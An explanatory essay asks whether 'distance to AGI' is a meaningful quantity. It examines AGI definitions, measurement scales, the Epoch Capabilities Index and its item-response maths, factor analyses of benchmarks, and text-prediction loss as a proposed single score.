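# Is "distance to AGI" a meaningful quantity?

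## What a "distance to AGI" would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people and tasks count and how well the AI must perform. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build AGI, and their leaders often describe it as a destination, with most of the distance covered, a couple of years to go and a few obstacles left. Describing it this way assumes that some quantity separates present systems from AGI and that someone could measure it, at least in principle. That assumption could be true or false whether AGI arrives soon or much later.

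### Percentages, years and lists

In August 2026, TIME published an estimate by Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, that the company had covered about 80% of the way to AGI. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), this was an internal estimate, and no universal scale exists on which a company could be at exactly 80%. Such a percentage also depends on the starting point, which the number alone doesn't specify. If a system is at 80 on a scale where AGI is at 100, it has covered 80% of the way from 0, but only half the way from 60, where an earlier model may have been.

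Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has more often spoken in years. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he put it two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The estimate fell by three years at the low end and seven at the high end in less than a year. The time left depends on the speed of progress as well as the distance remaining. Faster progress would explain the change, but so would an easier definition of AGI or a change of mind. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, which makes the estimate harder to read as a measurement.

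Hassabis has also listed problems that remain to be solved. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience, "has not been cracked yet". His list also includes better memory and more efficient use of the context window (the stretch of text that a model can take in at once). Counting these problems doesn't give a distance, because each counts as one however long it takes to solve. One good idea might settle continual learning next spring, or the problem might remain unsolved for a decade.

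Converting a percentage into years, or a list into a percentage, takes further assumptions. In spring 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come "within the next couple years", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. If progress began with OpenAI's founding in 2015 and continued at a steady pace, ten years for the first 70 to 80% would leave between two and a half and a little over four years. Brockman's estimate fits better if progress is speeding up, which he believes. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that his company can use AI to improve its AI, which makes development faster.

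### Where definitions put the end point

The end point of an AGI definition is the level of ability at which a system meets that definition. Kahn (2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, a graduate student who used it in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology that few people remembered (*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in the early 2000s while working with the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and others on a book about systems that could handle a wide range of problems.

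OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This end point moves as the labour market changes, and the work people pay for in 2036 will not be quite the same as it was in 2018.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper by Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers, sets a different end point. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, reasoning, memory and social cognition. By Kahn's account, it suggests that an AGI would have to match at least the median person in all ten, compared with a representative sample of adults with secondary schooling. Hassabis, who runs the company, requires "all the cognitive capabilities humans can and I mean all", according to a transcript in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. He includes a new theory of physics on the level of Einstein's,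 a new genre of art on the level of Mozart's or Picasso's, and the bodily control of elite athletes. The distance from the median adult to Einstein may well be greater than the distance from present systems to the median adult.

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, changes what is measured rather than how much of it is required. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it already knows. His benchmark, ARC-AGI, began as a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker must work out a hidden rule from a few examples. A system that has practised on an enormous amount of office work might outperform most office workers but need another enormous amount of practice to learn an unfamiliar trade. This system could be close to AGI by OpenAI's definition but far from it by Chollet's.

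The end point has also shifted over the decades, mostly towards easier definitions of AGI, which shorten the distance without any machine improving. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. That left the work a person can do at a computer. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to most of the economically valuable part of that work.

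AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gathers more than a dozen proposed tests and frameworks, starting with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, and concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

### A dimension, an end point and a unit

A distance to AGI would require a common dimension on which present systems and AGI both have a place, an end point that stays fixed, and a unit that stays the same size throughout. The road distance from London to Oxford meets all three requirements, since both cities are on the same road, Oxford doesn't move, and every mile is the same length.

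A common dimension is hard to find because AGI combines at least two properties. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the level of a system's intelligence from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but general. We can't say which of the two was nearer to AGI without deciding how much breadth is worth how much skill.

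Research on people gives some reason to hope for a single dimension. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many researchers credit this to a common factor called *g*, though others disagree. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can even be in tension, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Either way, we would need data on machines, not just people, to find out whether machines' abilities rise together.

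The end point can be arbitrary, as long as people agree on it. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in Musser's article. The Greenwich meridian is arbitrary too, but navigators can rely on it because everybody agreed to leave it where it is, and no such agreement exists for AGI.

One definition of AGI comes close to meeting all these demands. When Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the contract defined AGI as a technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to reporting by The Information that Kahn cites. Profit is a single dimension, $100 billion is a fixed end point and the dollar is a unit, so an accountant could state exactly how far a company's profits fall short. But hardly anyone would accept this shortfall as a distance to general intelligence, because a company can earn that much from a narrow product or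 lose money on a very able system. A dimension, an end point and a unit are necessary but not enough, because the dimension also has to measure general intelligence.

### Scales and tests

Even on a single dimension, numbers can convey more or less information. In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by how much they convey, and three of his types matter here.

- On an *ordinal* scale only the order carries meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal: the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second, and the runner-up may have beaten the next runner by a minute.
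- On an *interval* scale differences carry meaning too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as the step from 20 to 30. But zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
- On a *ratio* scale zero means none of the thing, and ratios carry meaning as well. A walk of ten kilometres is twice as long as a walk of five.

"Closer than last year" requires only an ordinal scale that includes both systems. "Halfway to AGI" requires at least an interval scale, as well as a start and an end point. On the Celsius scale, for example, water at 50 degrees is halfway from freezing to boiling. Finishing places in a race give only the order of the runners, so the runner in third place may have been right behind the winner or a lap behind.

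Most of the numbers in this debate come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. A count of right answers lies on a ratio scale, since 80 right answers are twice as many as 40. But the same score may be only an ordinal measure of ability, because the last ten questions can be much harder than the first ten, and the score doesn't show how much harder.

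Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Exams designed for people pose a particular problem when machines take them. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, but a machine with the same score may not be able to, as Mitchell warned in Scientific American.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. A school that gets money for exam results, for example, will teach to the exam. Science News reports that AI companies use benchmark results to guide model development, so they face a similar temptation.

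### Two models compared

Test scores leave a lot undecided, even when the tests are valid and nobody games them. In an invented example, two models take a mathematics test and a memory test, each scored out of 100. Model A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in memory, while Model B scores 60 and 70. If people score around 65 on both tests, Model A has the more jagged profile, meaning that its abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others.

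Models A and B have the same plain average, 65. If mathematics counts double, model A gets (2 × 90 + 40) / 3, which is about 73, and model B gets (2 × 60 + 70) / 3, about 63, so A is ahead.

If the end point is 80 on both tests, Model A lacks 40 points in memory and none in mathematics. Model B lacks 20 in mathematics and 10 in memory, for a total of 30, so B is nearer. Adding up the shortfalls this way gives A no credit for exceeding the end point by 10 points in mathematics. With that credit, A's total drops to 30 and the models tie again. If the end point is 90 in mathematics and 50 in memory, and neither model gets credit for exceeding it, A lacks 10 points and B lacks 30, so A is nearer.

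The spacing of the scores matters too. With a harder memory test, A might score 30 instead of 40 and B 50 instead of 70. B still ranks higher on memory, but A's plain average is now 60 and B's is 55, so they no longer tie. If the scores are only ordinal, there is no reason to treat one version of the memory test as more correct than the other.

The order of the two models therefore depends on choices that the scores do not determine. A definition of AGI can determine some of them. Google DeepMind's definition requires at least median performance in every faculty, so the weakest ability is decisive. This favours B, whose lower score is 60, over A, whose lower score is 40. OpenAI's charter requires only "most" work, so it could favour A in an economy that paid mainly for mathematics. Weights affect the order only when one model leads in some abilities and trails in others. A model with 95 in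 mathematics and 75 in memory would beat both A and B on both tests, so it would rank ahead of them under any weights.

### Four views

Some researchers hold that a single score can track the distance. The score could be based on an index of many benchmarks, how well a model predicts text, or the length of the tasks it completes. Others see progress as a series of ordered levels or milestones, each of which a system either has or has not reached. On another view, the distance is the computing power or research still needed to build AGI. Others deny that any such quantity exists. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, for example, argues that no capability threshold has particular significance.

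## The view that one score can track progress: indexes built from many tests

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

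The agreement between scores on different tests is the main reason to think a single number could track AI progress. If a model that improves at coding usually improves at mathematics and puzzles too, a summary of all its scores loses little information.

An index can also outlast any one test, because it can take in harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. A benchmark can compare models only while their scores fall between these extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly.

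### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods that let examiners compare students who sat exams of different difficulty.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index gives each model a capability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is the logistic function of a(C − D):

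expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% as C rises above D and zero as C falls below D.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 1 and 2, and every benchmark has a slope of 1. On a benchmark of difficulty 0, the models should score 73% and 88%. On a benchmark of difficulty 2, they should score 27% and 50%. The models are one unit apart in both cases, but the gap between their scores is 15 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one. On a very easy benchmark, of difficulty −3, they should score 98% and 99%, so it would hardly separate them.

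The slope determines how fast scores rise around the middle of the curve. ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 on the ECI, and WeirdML, a programming benchmark, has a slope of 0.08. Epoch AI compares the two at the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models of similar ability, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability.

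Epoch has only the scores, so it looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that would make the expected scores match the real ones. The calculation doesn't use release dates, computing power or the company behind each model.

### How overlapping tests link old and new models

Working backwards makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scored 27% on an easy benchmark and a new model scored 73% on a hard one. These two scores alone don't show how far apart the models are, but a third model that took both benchmarks can link them. Suppose it scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, a score of 73% puts a model one unit above the benchmark, and 27% puts it one unit below. The old model is then one unit below the easy benchmark and the third model is one unit above it, so the third model is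 two units above the old one. By the same reasoning, the new model is two units above the third, and therefore four above the old one.

The formula also predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy benchmark and the old model 5% on the hard one, which anyone with access to the models could check. Scientists date old timber in a similar way. They can place two trees that never lived at the same time in one sequence if the growth rings of a third tree overlap with both.

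Real scores are noisier than this, and the slopes are also unknown, so Epoch needs many overlaps. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes benchmarks comparable. Scores near the ends of the range carry little information about capability.

On 4 November 2026, Epoch announced a new way of estimating the index, in a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. The new method is Bayesian. It starts from wide ranges of possible values and uses the scores to work out which combinations are plausible. For each model, Epoch now publishes the average of the plausible values and an interval that contains 90% of them. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Publications* describes the new intervals as better justified than its earlier ones and adds that the method allows direct comparisons between models. Because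 the method estimates all the models together, it can give the share of plausible combinations in which one model is ahead of another.

### Current leaders and the acceleration since 2024

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, though neither did Epoch AI's own work to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch gives an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6) have nearly the same intervals, so the order of these three models is uncertain. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2, and the upper end of its interval, 130.1, is far below all three.

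The formula converts such gaps back into expected scores. GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150, which is 12.5 points below Claude Fable 5. On WeirdML, with the slope and difficulty above, the expected score rises from 59% for GPT-5 to 80% for Claude Fable 5. On ARC-AGI it rises from 72% to 97%, which is close to saturation.

Small differences on the index can also reverse when Epoch AI adds new results. In an older table, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro is two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but in the newer data GPT-5.2 is ahead by a quarter of a point.

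The index has risen faster since 2024. In September of that year OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score among reasoning models has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this change is real. Epoch fitted eight curves to past results, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted held-back results, mainly over the following six months. It did this for the ECI and three other measures: the length of tasks models can complete, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. For all but WeirdML, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest.

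A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained models for the test's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

The evidence for faster progress is good for programming and mathematics but much weaker for everything else, because the three measures that did show faster progress mostly cover those two fields. Models are easier to train in both fields because computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The measures also overlap, since the mathematics index shares several benchmarks with the ECI.

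### A scale without a zero or an end point

ECI scores are partly a matter of convention. In the worked example, we could multiply every capability and difficulty by 10, add 130 to each, and divide every slope by 10. The models would move from 1 and 2 to 140 and 150, the benchmarks from 0 and 2 to 130 and 150, and the slopes from 1 to 0.1. The first model's expected score on the easier benchmark would still be 73%, because it depends on 0.1 × (140 − 130), which equals 1, as before.

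The same holds for any stretch k and any shift m, because

(a/k) × ((kC + m) − (kD + m)) = a(C − D)

The shift and the stretch both cancel out, so no set of scores could show which version of the scale is correct, just as no measurement could show whether Celsius or Fahrenheit is correct.

Epoch has to choose a scale for its index, so it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other scores are relative to these two. GPT-5 is about 12 points above GPT-4.5 on this scale, but was about 0.6 units above it on the scale Ho and colleagues used in 2025.

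The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI calls absolute values on the index meaningless on their own and says the index has no maximum. It also has no score that marks AGI, so it can't show how much of the distance models have covered. The gain from GPT-4, at 126.2, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, would be about 74% of the way from GPT-4 to AGI if AGI were at 175, and about 49% if it were at 200.

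Giving people the same benchmarks and estimating their capability from the scores could provide an end point, but under the formula, the more capable of two test-takers has the higher expected score on every benchmark. If people beat a model at visual puzzles and lose to it on chemistry questions, no single value of C can account for both results. The more a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's, the less sense it makes to place both on one scale.

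Differences between models' scores are easier to defend, but they also depend on the choice to measure performance by odds, the share of marks a model gets divided by the share it misses. According to Epoch, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true of odds, because wherever a model starts, ten more points multiply its odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and by a little over two on WeirdML.

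However, we could rewrite the formula so that equal steps in C become unequal. If the slope is 1 and we replace C with S = e^C and D with T = e^D, the expected score becomes S / (S + T), and every prediction stays the same. Models at C = 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced on the old scale, but on the new one they are at about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second step is nearly three times as large as the first. Steady progress on the old scale is accelerating progress on the new one, and we can't use benchmark scores to choose between the two scales.

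Both scales rank the models in the same order. The claim that progress has sped up since 2024 is therefore about ECI points, and it may not hold for other quantities. For example, when Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

### What factor analyses have found

An index that gives each model one number rests on the assumption that one number is enough. Researchers test this with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of columns that accounts for the most variation between models. With ten benchmarks, this sum, called the first component, would explain 100% of the variance if they all measured the same thing and about 10% if they had nothing in common. When people take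 batteries of cognitive tests, the first component typically explains 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

The first studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor. Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, used principal components to predict how models would perform on other tasks, including tasks they carried out as agents.

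Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed the scores behind Epoch's own index. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

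Most of the larger analyses from 2026 again found one dominant factor, including Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. But Maimon and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, found eight factors, and *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, found two.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
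| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor, about 66% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | One component, 79% of variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 | Two dimensions |

The studies disagree partly because they used different rules for deciding which factors count. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than nearly all the factors that random numbers would produce. Maimon and colleagues used looser rules, which kept more factors. The samples also differ in quality. Zhu's 96 configurations include the same model at several effort settings, so they amount to fewer than 96 independent cases, and Krakauer's 90% comes from only 19 models.

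Even so, the first component is large in study after study, and often larger than in people. Benchmark scores do rise together, but it is much less clear why.

### Shared growth

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Among ten-year-olds alone, most of the correlation would disappear. AI models' scores on different tests could be correlated for a similar reason. Models from 2026 had more computing power, more data and better training methods than models from 2023, so they would do better on almost any pair of tests, even if the tests measured unrelated abilities.

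Zhu tried to remove this effect. For each benchmark, he subtracted the part of the score that a model's release date predicted and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. Before the adjustment, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. The adjustment lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points before he began, so he reports that the prediction failed.

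Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied models on a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor largely reflected the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. By Zhu's account, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Shared growth therefore explains much of the agreement between benchmarks, but a substantial part remained in both studies.

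Krakauer looked for a change over time instead. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. He links the drop to the arrival of reasoning models, which improved more at some things than at others. But the two groups had only eight and four models, far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. In Zhu's larger sample from July 2026, the first component explained 79% of the variance, which gives little sign that the general factor is breaking up.

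### The choice of tests

A factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests measure. Ai2 analysed more than 34,000 questions from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety. The safety benchmarks mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The software had no information about which benchmark each question came from, but it found two dimensions, one for reasoning and one for safety. With only the six reasoning benchmarks, the safety dimension would probably not have appeared. Ai2 acknowledges that a different selection of benchmarks could reveal different abilities. The models in the analysis all date from March 2025 or earlier.

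A test's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. BBQ, a social bias benchmark that researchers usually count as a safety test, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and hardly at all with the safety dimension. Many of its questions require a model to keep track of who is who in a short story, so a model that reasons poorly can look biased.

Epoch tries to choose benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible, but they favour abilities that people already test and pay for. An ability that no popular benchmark covers can't affect a model's ECI score, however much it matters for AGI. Epoch also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

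### The defenders' reply

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies but argue that it is still useful. The index takes few resources to build because it uses existing results, and it gives a plausible ranking of models. It also allows calculations that separate benchmarks don't. They combined it with data on computing power to estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. In simulations with artificial data, they could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

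Defenders can also answer the objection about shared growth. An index of progress is meant to track what newer models do better, so removing the effect of release date removes much of what it is for. Zhu likewise argues that the part of a score that rises with release date contains real progress. Similarly, a consumer price index measures how fast the cost of living is rising, even when rent and bread become more expensive for unrelated reasons.

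Researchers can measure how much one number leaves out. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, and predicted each from the other eleven benchmarks in his set. A three-factor summary predicted better than a one-factor summary, but the gain was only about 4% of the variance in the scores. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, for people who need more detail.

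I find this reply convincing for comparisons between models on the kinds of work that benchmarks cover.

The case for a single score is weaker for AGI, which by most definitions includes abilities that benchmarks leave out. An index built from benchmarks can't track those abilities, just as a price index can't track goods outside its basket.

Whether the ECI is evidence about untested abilities depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want them all and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a higher score would be a reason to expect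 progress on untested tasks only in the deep world. In the contingent world, developers would have to work on those tasks separately.

Epoch takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark of unusual tasks that no developer had trained for. If the models with the highest general scores also did best on it, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

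## Text-prediction loss as the single score

Language models are first trained to predict text, and developers add everything else afterwards. If one underlying ability determines how well models perform on unrelated tasks, skill at prediction is an obvious candidate. It is also easy to test on any new text, because nobody has to write exam questions or decide how to mark the answers.

### Average surprise

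A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its surprise at the token that does come next is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and its loss is the average surprise over a text it hasn't seen before. For a text of n tokens, to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

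loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A token that the model was certain of adds nothing to the loss, while one that it thought nearly impossible adds a great deal.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprises are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, their average, is about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4. A model would get the same perplexity if it always gave equal probability to four tokens, including the correct one. Because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, researchers also call it log-perplexity.

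Loss also measures how far a model could compress the text. Better predictions save space because a storage scheme can give likely tokens shorter codes, with about 1 bit for a token with probability 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8.

Loss has a true zero, at which the model predicts every token with certainty, and a fall of 0.1 is the same reduction in surprise wherever it starts. The ECI has neither property. Loss is therefore a ratio scale for surprise, but like a count of right answers, it may be only an ordinal measure of ability.

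### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, used loss to estimate how far language models were from human-level work. They called their method the Direct Approach.

Loss on human writing has a floor above zero, because even a perfect predictor couldn't be sure whether a novelist's next word would be "dark" or "gloomy". A model's loss is this floor plus a gap, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies in human writing.

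Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote a text. If a person wrote it, the logarithm of the judge's odds in favour of a person rises by an average of exactly the gap per token. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 requires a rise of ln 99, or about 4.6. That takes about 460 tokens, roughly a page, if the gap is 0.01, and about 4,600 tokens, the length of a short paper, if it is 0.001.

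Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that if a model can write a whole scientific paper that a judge can't tell from a real one, it can do the work that goes into such a paper. Real judges need more text than an ideal judge to tell the difference, so they corrected for this. They used scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from computing power and data, to estimate how much computing power it would take to produce such a model. They treated the answer as an upper limit, because developers might find a way to get a model to do the same work with less.

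The Direct Approach has the dimension, end point and unit that a distance needs. Its main weakness is that researchers can only estimate the floor. If the estimated gap is 0.01 and the floor estimate could be off by 0.005 in either direction, the judge would need anywhere from about 310 to 920 tokens. If the estimated gap were 0.001, the same error would be larger than the gap itself, and the result would be useless.

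Developers found another way, which was to teach reasoning models to solve long problems through further training that had little to do with imitating human prose. A judge can recognize a model by its style in the first paragraph even when the model's proof is correct, so failing the judge's test is weak evidence that a model can't do the work.

### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a new case for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026). He divides AI development into two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of data and acquires abilities that nobody designed. Developers then bring out these abilities with prompts, further training on examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In his view, pretraining creates the intelligence, and loss is the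 main measure of it.

Pachocki matches values of the loss with abilities. On OpenAI's current test data, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99, and it could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). OpenAI's models made major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects more such advances between 0.68 and 0.7.

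If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76. In the window Pachocki describes, it would be about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options at every token.

One argument for using loss is that benchmarks saturate quickly. Pachocki says that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated around GPT-4, and that giving those older models most modern tests would make little sense. Loss still distinguishes between the newest models. According to Mint's *Explained*, he argues that a measure based on perplexity could become a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

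He also concedes four weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It doesn't capture progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

Another difficulty is that people matched the abilities to the values only afterwards. Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't clear beforehand what would appear at each value, and he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.7. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The blogger thezvi quotes this remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and questions whether lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since many things about the models were improving at the same time.

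Loss itself is easier to forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But on individual problems, larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Forecasting loss can therefore help forecast average performance on an existing test, but this is much less than knowing what a new model will be able to do.

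### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

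Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index but differ by only about 0.002 in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

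GPT-4.5 is a harder case for loss because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Loss therefore fails even as a ranking of what finished systems can do. It works better when the systems' later training is similar. For example, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss has the higher index score.

The same thing happened over a longer period. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between them, scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. Loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3, and according to Free Press Journal it fell much faster in 2026. Anyone using loss to measure distance to AGI would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress for most of three years, even though its models were learning to reason during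 that time.

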